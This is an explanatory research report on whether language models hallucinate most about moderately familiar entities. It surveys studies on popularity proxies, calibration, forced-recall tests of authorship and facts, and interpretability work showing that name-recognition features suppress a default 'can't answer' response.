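# Whether language models make more confident errors about moderately familiar entities than about unseen ones

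## What the question asks and how familiarity, error and confidence are measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state false things fluently and with no sign of doubt. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. A model might be expected to do worst on names absent from the text it was trained on. Another view is that it does worst on moderately familiar names, because it may decline to answer about someone who never appeared in that text, answer correctly about a celebrity, and make up facts about someone who appeared only occasionally.

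In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, on names of these kinds. They published the results in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on the inner workings of models. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered basketball. Asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it replied that it could find no such sports figure. It also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a little-known researcher. For Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write.

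The model declined to answer about the minor researcher but gave a false answer about the prominent one. A handful of prompts can't establish error rates, but these show that obscurity alone need not produce the error. Karpathy's name was familiar enough for the model to produce a plausible paper in the right field, but not his actual publications.

### How a model comes to answer or decline

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. When the Anthropic researchers had Haiku continue text in this way from the opening "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with pickleball. Sentences that start this way nearly always go on to name a sport, so naming one is a good prediction whether or not it is true.

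*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that this kind of training produces errors even when every sentence in the training text is true. It shows that a model's error rate in writing statements is at least about twice its error rate in the easier task of sorting true statements from false ones. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the argument implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

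Developers then train the base model further, on sample conversations and with rewards for good replies, until it behaves as an assistant. At this stage it learns abstention, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". How often it abstains depends heavily on the rewards. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility...* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" and found that this directly controlled the trade-off between gaining right answers and avoiding wrong ones. Most public tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can only help a model's score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, blame this scoring for much of the guessing that remains after later training.

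Two models with the same stored facts can make very different numbers of mistakes, because a wrong answer requires both that recall fails and that the model answers anyway. Exposure (how often a name or fact occurred in the training text) affects both. More exposure reduces errors by making recall more likely, but it also adds errors by making the model more likely to attempt an answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how recognising a name can switch off a default refusal. If willingness to answer rises at lower exposure than recall does, errors will be concentrated in the middle band of familiarity, where the model is willing to answer but often can't recall the fact.

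### Where the middle lies

An unseen entity is a person, place, work or other named thing absent from the training text. Researchers usually make up names for unseen entities, because it is hard to show that a real name is missing from trillions of words. An entity is well known if the model can recall most of the facts people ask for about it. It is moderately familiar if the model recognises it but cannot recall most facts about it. Familiarity depends on the model as well as the entity, so the same footballer may be moderately familiar to a small model and well known to a large one.

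Few studies test recognition and recall separately. Most rank entities by some public measure of popularity and divide the ranking into a head, a torso and a tail, and the torso is easily mistaken for the moderately familiar band. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) built a widely cited set of about 18,000 questions this way. It divided each ranking where cumulative popularity, counted from the top, reached one third and two thirds of the total. Because popularity is so concentrated, the groups have very different sizes. Among titles in the film database IMDb, ranked by votes, the head holds 767, the torso 4,113 and the tail about 7.5 million, so a torso title is in the top 0.06%. In DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, the same rule puts about 17% of entities in the head and torso together.

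Studies differ just as much in how unfamiliar their least familiar group is. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) drew questions from Wikipedia articles marked as good quality and graded their difficulty by how central each page is in a network of links. Even the hardest of its ten grades covers subjects with a decent Wikipedia article, which the tested models had presumably all trained on. It tested unseen entities separately, using invented names. *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) ranked academic papers by citations. Papers with four citations or fewer make up 44% of its 1.9 million, and such papers are almost absent from the two open collections of training text that it searched.

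"Tail" can mean "rare but seen" in one study and "close to unseen" in another. A steady rise in errors from head to tail in a Wikipedia-based test is compatible with a peak at moderate familiarity, because even the tail entities may have appeared in the model's training data.

### Counts that stand in for exposure

The right measure of familiarity would be how often the model's training text mentions an entity. Most companies keep that text private, so researchers use popularity as a proxy. Mallen, Asai and colleagues used monthly Wikipedia page views for PopQA, the question set they introduced in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022). They noted that companies had not released the training text of models such as GPT-3, and that nobody knew whether counts from public text also applied to private training text.

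Page views measure what people read, which may not match what people write. They also keep changing after a model's training ends. For this reason, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, stopped their count at the end of 2024, and they cited Greenland as an example where later interest would mislead. The number of Wikipedia language editions that cover an entity is more stable but coarse, since a two-line stub counts as much as a long article. Citation counts suit academic papers and little else, and they track other scholars' use of a paper more closely than its presence on the open web.

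Counting an entity's mentions directly in open training text can give wrong totals, because a string search does not identify what each match refers to. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Buffalo, which may be a city, an American football team or an animal. A search for "Buffalo Bills" misses passages that call the team "the Bills", while a search that includes nicknames also returns passages about the wrong Buffalo. In the paper's test on Wikipedia, the share of correct matches fell to 27% for one search that ignored capitalization and included alternative names. It stayed above 97% for the paper's own method, which works out what each mention refers to. Zhong and colleagues found that counts of paper titles changed with capitalization and punctuation. Web search counts were even less reliable. A paper with no citations and the short title "Is this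 tragic or comic" returned 49.3 million Google hits.

Studies disagree about how closely the proxies follow text counts. They mostly report a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put entities in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Study | Measures compared | Entities | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) | Popularity score and mentions in the Pile, an open training corpus | 525 | 0.81 |
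| Mozafari and colleagues | Page views and mentions in the full training text of OLMo, an open model | 2,000 | 0.76 |
| *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) | Page views and mentions in a sample of Wikipedia | 35,868 | 0.35 |

The 0.76 correlation could come almost entirely from the gap between very rare and very common entities. For each of five types of entity, Mozafari and colleagues drew 5,000 at random, then kept only the 200 with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most. A measure that separated these two groups perfectly but ordered the entities within each at random would score about 0.75. Within the rare group, the average correlation was only 0.10, and it was practically zero for people and places. Page views can therefore distinguish rare entities from common ones, but they can't reliably rank the rare ones. The comparison also left out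 the 4,600 entities of each type in between, which would include any moderately familiar ones.

The 0.35 figure is also limited because it rests on mentions in only 200,000 articles. Dell Technologies appeared just once in that sample, perhaps because most writers call it "Dell". *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) instead compares page views with the probability that 22 models assign to each entity's name. The correlation averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85, though a model may assign a high probability to a name made of ordinary words even if it has rarely seen that name. These proxies are good enough to compare broad groups, but they can misjudge the familiarity of many individual entities, which blurs any peak in confident errors among moderately familiar ones.

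### An entity and a fact about it

Even a perfect count of an entity's mentions would not measure how often a model has seen a particular fact about it. As the Karpathy example suggests, a model can have seen a name thousands of times and the fact in question once or never. The estimate by Kalai and colleagues concerns birthdays that appear once, however famous the person is.

Studies often estimate exposure to a fact by co-occurrence, the number of passages or documents that contain both the subject of the question and its answer. Gottesman and colleagues trained small models on Wikipedia text in which they had labelled every entity, so they could compare several counts with accuracy on PopQA. The number of passages mentioning both subject and answer tracked accuracy most closely, ahead of page views and mentions of either one alone. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in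 Pretraining* (2025) reports that the frequency of a fact strongly predicts its recall across languages.

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) show that the two kinds of exposure can differ widely. They asked ChatGPT for the birthplaces of basketball players. Among the questions it got wrong, the correct city was usually well known, with a median of 75 Wikipedia language editions, but the player and city appeared together in a median of only one document. Co-occurrence is also an imperfect measure, because a document can mention two names without stating how they are connected.

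### Three readings of confidence

Researchers read a model's confidence from the probabilities it gives to its own words, from its own statement ("I am 90% sure"), or from agreement among repeated answers to the same question. Ni and colleagues use token probabilities. For an answer of T tokens, they average the probability of each token given those before it:

$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} P(g_i \mid g_{<i})$$

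Averaging token probabilities can overstate a model's confidence in a well-known name. Suppose a model is unsure which film director to name and gives the first token of its choice a probability of 0.30. If the name is famous, the remaining tokens are easy to predict from the first and might have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.99. The average is 0.76, but the probability of the whole name, which is the product of the three numbers, is only 0.29.

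Measuring stated confidence requires no access to the model's internals, but models that aren't specially trained to state their confidence often do it badly. Measuring agreement between answers requires several runs, and the result can contradict the tone of each answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Each answer was exact and unhedged, but the disagreement between them suggests very low confidence.

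A confident error is a wrong answer whose confidence exceeds some threshold, so a count of these errors means little without the threshold and the way confidence was measured. For example, ten wrong answers with a confidence of 0.75 would all count as confident errors at a threshold of 0.7, but none would at 0.8.

Many studies report the expected calibration error, or ECE, which measures how far confidence strays from accuracy. The researcher sorts N answers into groups by confidence, takes the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages those distances, weighting each by the number of answers in the group:

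$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

In an example with ten answers, six have an average confidence of 0.9 and three of those are right, so confidence and accuracy differ by 0.4. The other four have an average confidence of 0.4 and two are right, a difference of 0.1. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each difference by the group's share of the answers, which gives 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28. The overconfidence gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy, is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, because underconfidence in the group of four partly cancels overconfidence in the group of six. The ECE adds both differences regardless of direction, so a high ECE alone does not prove overconfidence.

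### Four versions of the claim

"More confident errors about moderately familiar entities" can mean at least four things. Models might give the most wrong answers about these entities per question asked, including questions they decline to answer, or per question they attempt. Their wrong answers about these entities might carry the highest confidence, or their confidence might exceed their accuracy by the widest margin.

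Counting errors per question instead of per attempt can change the conclusion. Sun and colleagues divide wrong answers by all questions, whereas HalluLens divides them by attempts for its main error rate. In the HalluLens results, Llama-3.1-8B declined 83% of questions and got 48% of the rest wrong, while GPT-4o declined 4% and got 45% of the rest wrong. Their error rates per attempt are similar, but Llama got about 8% of all questions wrong and GPT-4o about 43%.

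The same thing can happen between popularity bands. In the invented results below, one model gets 100 questions in each band. Its average confidence in correct answers is 0.80 in the middle band and 0.95 for well-known entities.

| Band | Declined | Right | Wrong | Wrong per question | Wrong per attempt | Average confidence when wrong | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen | 80 | 0 | 20 | 20% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
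| Moderately familiar | 30 | 35 | 35 | 35% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Well known | 0 | 90 | 10 | 10% | 10% | 0.85 | 0.04 |

Every column describes the same model. Moderately familiar entities have the worst result per question and the largest gap. Unseen entities have the worst result per attempt, and the most confident mistakes are about well-known entities.

Two features of test design can determine the result before any model answers. If the test forbids abstention, all 100 questions about unseen entities produce wrong answers, while the middle band produces only 65 even if every forced guess is wrong, so the middle band no longer has the higher error rate per question. If the unseen entities are invented people, no answer about them can be right, so the error rate per attempt is 100% however rarely the model answers, and the overconfidence gap equals the model's average confidence in those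 answers.

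## How accuracy rises with exposure when the model must answer

Forcing a model to answer every question gives a poor estimate of how often an assistant would mislead its users, because a real assistant can decline. But it does isolate recall, because the model's willingness to answer no longer affects the result. The model will be wrong whenever it can neither recall the fact nor guess it correctly.

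### The long-tail finding

In late 2022, two groups of researchers independently found that language models answer questions about common facts well and questions about rare ones badly. One group's paper, *When Not to Trust Language Models*, introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions made from facts drawn at random from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. The facts cover 16 relationships, such as occupation, director and place of birth, and fixed templates turn them into questions such as "In what city was [name] born?" The researchers tested ten models with a prompt that offered no way to decline, and they counted any reply without an accepted answer as wrong.

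OpenAI's GPT-3 got 35% of the questions right, and GPT-Neo 20B, a smaller open model, got 25%. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, the scores were 19% and 16%, so GPT-3's lead shrank from ten points to three. Most of the benefit of size came from subjects with more than 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month.

Page views are only a proxy for exposure. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted mentions in the training text itself, which the developers of two model families, BLOOM and GPT-Neo, had released. For a question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000. The counts are rough, because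 when the researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions, only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

People given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, and GPT-Neo models given the right paragraph showed the same reversed trend. The difficulty with rare facts was therefore in recalling them rather than in understanding the questions.

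Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether exposure causes higher accuracy. They trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns) on a large collection of web text. They then picked 100 questions from each band of exposure, deleted every document that matched them, about 30% of the collection, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many matching documents. The two models barely differed on questions that had few, because the first had rarely answered those correctly either.

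Neither study tested entities the models had never seen. PopQA draws its subjects from entities with Wikipedia pages, and Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with no matching documents because a count of zero probably meant that their software had misidentified a name. Larger models still show the pattern. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), describes failures on rare knowledge as persistent even though scaling has improved average performance.

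### When frequency predicts little

Some answers are easy to guess. On PopQA's questions about which country something is in, accuracy was high and showed no trend with popularity, probably because the country can often be guessed from the name. When asked for the colour of something, models tended to give a common answer such as red. Guesses like these raise accuracy on entities the model barely knows, so accuracy rises less with popularity.

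How often an entity is named also predicts little about accuracy when the fact in question is rare. Among questions whose main entity and answer appeared together in fewer than five training documents, Kandpal and colleagues found no relationship between accuracy and how often the entity appeared on its own.

A study of medical coding found almost no link between how common a concept was and how often models gave non-existent codes for it. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 to assign codes to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. The codes come from SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue that gives each clinical concept a number. When the researchers marked the phrases for the models, between 14% and 19% of the codes they returned did not exist in the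 current US edition. The researchers estimated how common each concept was from 100,000 discharge summaries. The correlation between this estimate and the rate of non-existent codes was −0.04, a negligible tendency for rarer concepts to receive more of them.

This result is weaker evidence against the long-tail finding than it looks. The correlation covers only codes that don't exist, but roughly three quarters of the wrong codes from Claude Opus 4.6, which got about 55% of its codes wrong, were real codes for other concepts. The frequency measure is also a poor guide to how often a concept appears with its code in training data. The phrases that produced the most non-existent codes were mainly abbreviations from routine blood tests, such as MCV and MCHC. Hospital notes are full of these abbreviations but presumably seldom include their codes, so the training data could contain a concept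 thousands of times and its code almost never.

### Errors in naming the authors of papers

Zhong and colleagues ran a more recent and much finer-grained test of forced recall. They sorted 9,108 academic papers from eight disciplines into 13 bins by citation count, from 0–2 up to more than 4,096. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the title and year of each paper and asked who wrote it. They instructed the models to return only a list of names, which ruled out answering "I don't know".

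Most papers have several authors, so the researchers scored each answer by degree. They counted the correct names (M), the names the model made up or misattributed (H) and the true authors it left out (U), and calculated the error as:

$$\text{HR}_2 = \frac{|H| + |U|}{|M| + |H| + |U|}$$

If a paper has four authors and the model lists four names, two of them right, then M, H and U are all 2 and the error is 4/6, or 67%. This is harsher than counting only the share of listed names that are wrong, which would give 50%.

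The error rate exceeded 98% in all three models for papers with 0–2 citations. For the most cited papers, it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The decline held in every discipline. In a regression that controlled for discipline, year, title length and number of authors, each doubling of citations cut the odds of an error by about a third.

The share of listed names that were false falls steadily with each doubling of citations, but the decline is shallow for most papers. Averaged over the three models, it fell from 98% in the lowest citation bin to 86% for papers with 129–256 citations, then to 24% in the top bin. More than four fifths of the improvement occurs among papers with more than 256 citations, which make up only 1.5% of the 1.9 million from which the researchers drew their sample. The models got nearly all the authors wrong even for papers with 100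 citations, which are well known by academic standards.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that forcing the models to answer may overstate how often a deployed assistant would make up authors. The models also inflated the error further by adding names to short author lists. For papers with a single author, they gave 2.5 names on average, 2.3 of them false.

### Picking out an answer the model can't produce

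A model that fails to name a paper's authors may never have stored the names, or may have stored them but be unable to retrieve them. To distinguish these cases, Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-4o a multiple-choice version of the task. It had to choose the true author list over three false lists of the same length, made of random names from the same discipline. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time, so the researchers rescaled accuracy *a* to (*a* − 0.25)/0.75, which puts guessing at 0% and a perfect score at 100%.

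On this scale GPT-4o scored 79% even for papers with 0–2 citations, for which its recall score (100% minus the error) was 1%. The researchers conclude that failures on obscure papers are mainly retrieval failures. They describe the gap between the two scores as an inverted U, smaller at both ends of the citation range than in the middle. They relate this to a theory of human memory in which people recall something by first bringing a candidate to mind and then recognising it as right. On that theory, the gap should be small when a memory is too weak even for recognition, largest at intermediate strength, and small again once direct recall works.

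The scores match the second half of this account much better than the first. With random false lists, the gap starts at 78 points, rises to 91 and then falls to 36. The high starting gap shows little sign of memories too weak for recognition, although one would expect weak memories of papers that barely appear in open training text.

The false lists may have made the choice too easy. Real co-authors often share a country, an institution or a narrow specialism, while names drawn at random from all of medicine or physics do not. A model could favour the list that looks like a plausible team or suits the title, without having stored who wrote the paper. To address a version of this problem, the researchers repeated the test with harder lists. In the hardest version, they kept the true first author and replaced one other name with a real collaborator of that first author. For papers with a single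 author, they offered three of that author's collaborators as alternatives.

| Citations | Recall score | Choice score, random names | Gap | Choice score, real collaborators | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.9% | 78.9% | 78.0 | 52.8% | 51.9 |
| 17–32 | 3.3% | 92.5% | 89.2 | 65.5% | 62.2 |
| 129–256 | 7.5% | 98.3% | 90.9 | 78.7% | 71.2 |
| 513–1,024 | 18.2% | 99.7% | 81.5 | 81.8% | 63.7 |
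| 2,049–4,096 | 37.3% | 99.2% | 61.9 | 86.5% | 49.2 |
| Over 4,096 | 64.5% | 100.0% | 35.5 | 94.5% | 30.0 |

When real collaborators replaced the random names, the score in the lowest bin fell from 79% to 53%, so the random names had made recognition look easier than it was, mostly for obscure papers. The rise in the gap towards the middle also became clearer, at 19 points instead of 13. Even 53% may be too high, because if the three false lists replace different authors, the true list shares the most names with the other three, and someone who had never heard of any of the authors could pick it out that way.

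The middle of the table comes close to the report's definition of moderate familiarity. For papers with 129–256 citations, GPT-4o usually chose the right author list but hardly ever recalled it. The match with the definition is not exact, because choosing the right list shows some knowledge of the answer, not just recognition of the title. The gap between the two scores peaks here, but errors do not, since recall was still better than for obscure papers, if only by a few points. The gap widens at first because the choice score rises faster than recall, then narrows as the choice score nears its ceiling and recall keeps climbing.

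### Facts that models store but don't recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for the same split with a stricter method and many more models. They tested whether each model had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles by showing it the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, then either asking it to continue or asking a direct question. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded at either task. They tested recall with four short questions, asked without the passage. Two followed the article's order, and two reversed it, for instance by naming a band's bassist and asking for the band. A fact counted as recalled only if the model got all four questions right, each in a majority of graded attempts.

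They asked the recall questions with and without "thinking", in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each fact then falls into one of the categories below, except for about 1% or fewer that models answered by thinking despite failing the storage test.

| Model | Not stored | Stored, not recalled even with thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
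| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 28.9% | 3.6% | 10.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3% | 32.8% | 7.4% | 23.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro had stored about 98% of the facts but could recall only 72% directly. Kandpal and colleagues had estimated, by extrapolating from the BLOOM models, that a model would need more than a quintillion parameters to match people on rare questions. At least for facts from Wikipedia, the best current models seem to have solved most of the storage problem, and recall is now the larger obstacle.

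Retrieval still depends on popularity. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least viewed and most viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a difference of five points. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 63% of the rare ones and 85% of the popular ones, a difference of 21 points. Thinking helped more with the rare facts and cut this difference to 12.5 points.

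The test exaggerates the overall gap between storage and recall, because a fact counts as stored after one success but as recalled only after four. The passage may also help a model guess some answers, although the researchers tried to remove guessable ones. Neither problem readily explains why models recall stored facts so much less well for rare subjects, since the same standard applied to rare and common subjects. However, comparing only the top and bottom fifths would miss a peak or dip in the middle.

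As with the author lists, one kind of failure in the table peaks at an intermediate level of knowledge while total failures keep falling. The share of facts that a model has stored but can't recall even with thinking rises from 13% in the smallest Gemma to 33% in the 12B version, then falls to 11% in Gemini 3 Pro. Total failures fall from about 98% to about 13% over the same range of models.

### A sign of prominence before the answer begins

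The models in the authorship test could not decline to answer, but some models carry information they could have used to decide when to decline. Zhong and colleagues examined two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, on the same 9,108 papers. They recorded each model's internal activity at the last token of the prompt, before it had written any name, and fitted a linear formula to predict the logarithm of the paper's citation count from that activity. The formula accounted for about 60% of the variation in both models. A formula based on the title's wording alone accounted for 13%, so the models' activity reflects more than how popular the topic sounds.

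The models also made fewer errors about papers with a higher value on this internal signal of prominence. Qwen's average error was 99% for the tenth of papers with the lowest signal and 84% for the tenth with the highest. The signal statistically accounted for 67% of the association between citations and error in Qwen and 52% in Mistral.

To test whether such internal activity affects the answers, the researchers altered it while each model answered questions about 50 papers it normally attributed correctly. They shifted the activity away from the pattern typical of correct answers and towards the pattern typical of wrong ones. The error rate rose from 10% to 70% in Qwen and from 36% to 82% in Mistral. Part of that rise is due to general disruption, since random shifts of the same size raised the error rate to between 30% and 48% in Qwen and to about 50% in Mistral. Shifting the activity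 along the direction that predicts citations produced error rates of 58% in Qwen and 64% in Mistral, again higher than any random shift did.

Pushing the model towards correct answers did not help with papers it got wrong. Activity linked to prominence can evidently disturb recall, but strengthening it doesn't supply a missing name. A forced-answer test can't show whether a model uses such a signal to decide when to decline.

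### What a peak in the middle would require

When models must answer, none of these studies finds more errors about moderately familiar entities than about obscure ones. The error rate falls as exposure rises, quickly where the training text often states the fact and slowly elsewhere, except on some questions that are easy to guess. If errors peak at moderate familiarity once models may decline, it must be because models decline more often about obscure entities. Accuracy when models must answer also does not measure how confident they are in their wrong answers.

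A small difference in abstention could move the peak in wrong answers from the least familiar entities to moderately familiar ones. In the authorship test, GPT-4o's error was 99% for papers with 0–2 citations and 94% for those with 65–128. If it had declined one in ten questions about the obscure papers and none about the better-known ones, about 89% of all questions about the obscure papers would have ended in a wrong answer, against 94% for the better-known ones. This calculation treats the error score as the share of answers that were wrong.

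## How recognising a name switches off "I don't know"

Several research groups have examined language models' internal activity to see how the models decide whether to answer or decline. In some models, a signal that the name is familiar strongly influences the decision.

### Declining by default

Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default. The Anthropic researchers found this by breaking the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns of activity that each tend to accompany a recognisable concept, such as basketball or first names. They then traced how features strengthen or suppress one another as the model produces the first word of a reply. One group, which they labelled "can't answer", is active when the assistant questions a user's premise or says that it lacks information. Features that are active in almost any conversation with a user switch this group on. "Unknown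 name" features, which also seem to be on by default when a name appears, strengthen it further.

When the prompt was about Michael Batkin, an invented athlete, some features pushed the model to name a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweighed them and the model began its reply with an apology. Michael Jordan's name activated features specific to Jordan, which activated "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "basketball".

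To test this account, the researchers artificially changed how active the features were. Activating the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes made it produce words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport. But activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and most interventions had to be far stronger than the features' natural activity to have an interesting effect. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

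The researchers give the false answer about Andrej Karpathy as an example of the mechanism failing without their intervention. None of the "known answer" features were active when the question was about Josh Batson, the little-known researcher. Karpathy's name activated several of the same features as Jordan's, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper, so the invented answer depended on them.

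Anthropic says such misfires can happen when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. The Karpathy case suggests they can also happen when the model knows the person's field but not the particular fact in question.

This evidence comes from four prompts in one model, and only the Karpathy prompt produced a natural error. Larger samples would take a lot of labour with this method. Anthropic reported that tracing a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort and still captured only a fraction of the model's computation.

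### Known and unknown names in Gemma

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found a similar signal in small open models, using many more names. They worked with Google's Gemma 2 models and repeated the main tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

Their tool was the sparse autoencoder. A model's internal state at a given token is a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to a single concept. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that converts this list, *x*, into a much longer list, *a(x)*, in which nearly every entry is zero. It then rebuilds the original list from the few entries that remain:

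$$a(x) = \text{JumpReLU}(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad x \approx a(x)W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

JumpReLU sets an entry to zero if it falls below a learned threshold. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises non-zero entries, which encourages each entry to respond to something specific. Each entry *j* has a direction *d<sub>j</sub>*, the pattern it contributes when the network rebuilds *x*. Researchers can imitate a more active entry by replacing the model's state *x* with *x* + α*d<sub>j</sub>*, a technique called steering.

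Ferrando and colleagues asked each model for several facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded "any in-between", meaning every entity about which the model got exactly one fact right. Those entities come close to the definition of moderately familiar.

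The labels also measure recall, not recognition. A name that appeared many times in the training data would count as unknown if the model got every fact about it wrong. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may be inaccurate, since they wanted only a reasonable separation between two groups. That is enough to search for the signal, but it doesn't show how the signal behaves between the extremes.

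They then looked for entries that were active on most names in one group and few in the other. The entries that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers of the model and worked for all four types of entity. In Gemma 2 2B, the best "unknown" entry was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the film title "20 Angry Men". The "unknown" entries were also more active on songs released after the models' training data ended.

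Steering changed how often the models declined to answer. On 100 questions about unknown entities, Gemma 2 2B declined some of the time without steering. Adding the "unknown" direction raised the refusal rate to nearly 100% for every type of entity, and removing that direction from the model's weights reduced it sharply. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Llama. The added directions were about twice the size of the model's internal state.

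The autoencoders were trained on the base version of Gemma, but the directions found with them also controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that pretraining produces the recognition signal and later training connects it to saying "I don't know".

The same signal also affects recall. Some attention heads move facts from where the name appears to where the model writes its answer. These heads drew less on unknown names than on known ones, and steering the model towards "unknown" made them draw less even on known names. Recognition may therefore improve recall as well as make the model more willing to answer. That would narrow the gap between willingness and recall, which is needed for confident errors to peak at moderately familiar names.

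A separate test took questions that a chat model answered rather than declined, and checked for signs that the answer would be wrong. The best entry separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even when the model answered, then, it carried some information about whether the answer would be wrong.

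### Famous names and missing facts

A model can recognise names nearly perfectly and still recall very little about them. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured recognition and recall in four versions of Bielik, a Polish family of models. The names covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, and each type had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones that sound Polish. Each prompt asked for one sentence saying who or what the name was.

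Brzezinka read the models' internal activity at the end of the prompt, before they wrote anything, and looked for familiarity in two ways. The simpler one measures how concentrated the activity is. If neuron *i* has activity *a<sub>i</sub>*, its share is

$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

and the sum of the squared shares is 1 when a single neuron does all the work and 1/*n* when *n* neurons contribute equally. A related measure uses the entropy of the shares, and Brzezinka reports the better of the two. The other way is to train a simple classifier to tell famous names from invented ones. The table compares these detection scores for athletes with the number of famous athletes about whom all five sampled answers were correct.

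| Bielik model | AUROC, concentration of activity | AUROC, trained classifier | Fully correct of 42, strict grading | Fully correct of 42, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0.991 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 1.000 | 2 | 16 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 0.990 | 10 | 24 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 0.997 | 19 | 33 |

The smallest model could tell famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but it reliably described at most six of the 42. Its typical mistake was to identify the person correctly and add a false achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Strict grading exaggerates the problem because it also penalised answers cut short by the length limit, but the gap between recognition and recall is still wide under lenient grading.

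The models treated obscure names, the middle group in the design, much more like invented names than famous ones. Among athletes, the concentration measures separated obscure names from famous ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00, but from invented ones with an AUROC of only 0.70 to 0.82. For the 1.5B model, even the famous athletes are only moderately familiar.

Among the famous athletes, internal activity predicted wrong answers poorly, and the results varied with the model and the grading standard. Agreement between the five sampled answers predicted them better, with an AUROC of up to 0.87 across all the athletes.

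The four models hardly ever used their recognition signal to decline to answer. In an audit of 2,520 answers about athletes, two were refusals and one was evasive. The 11B model gave both refusals, one about an obscure athlete and one about an invented one.

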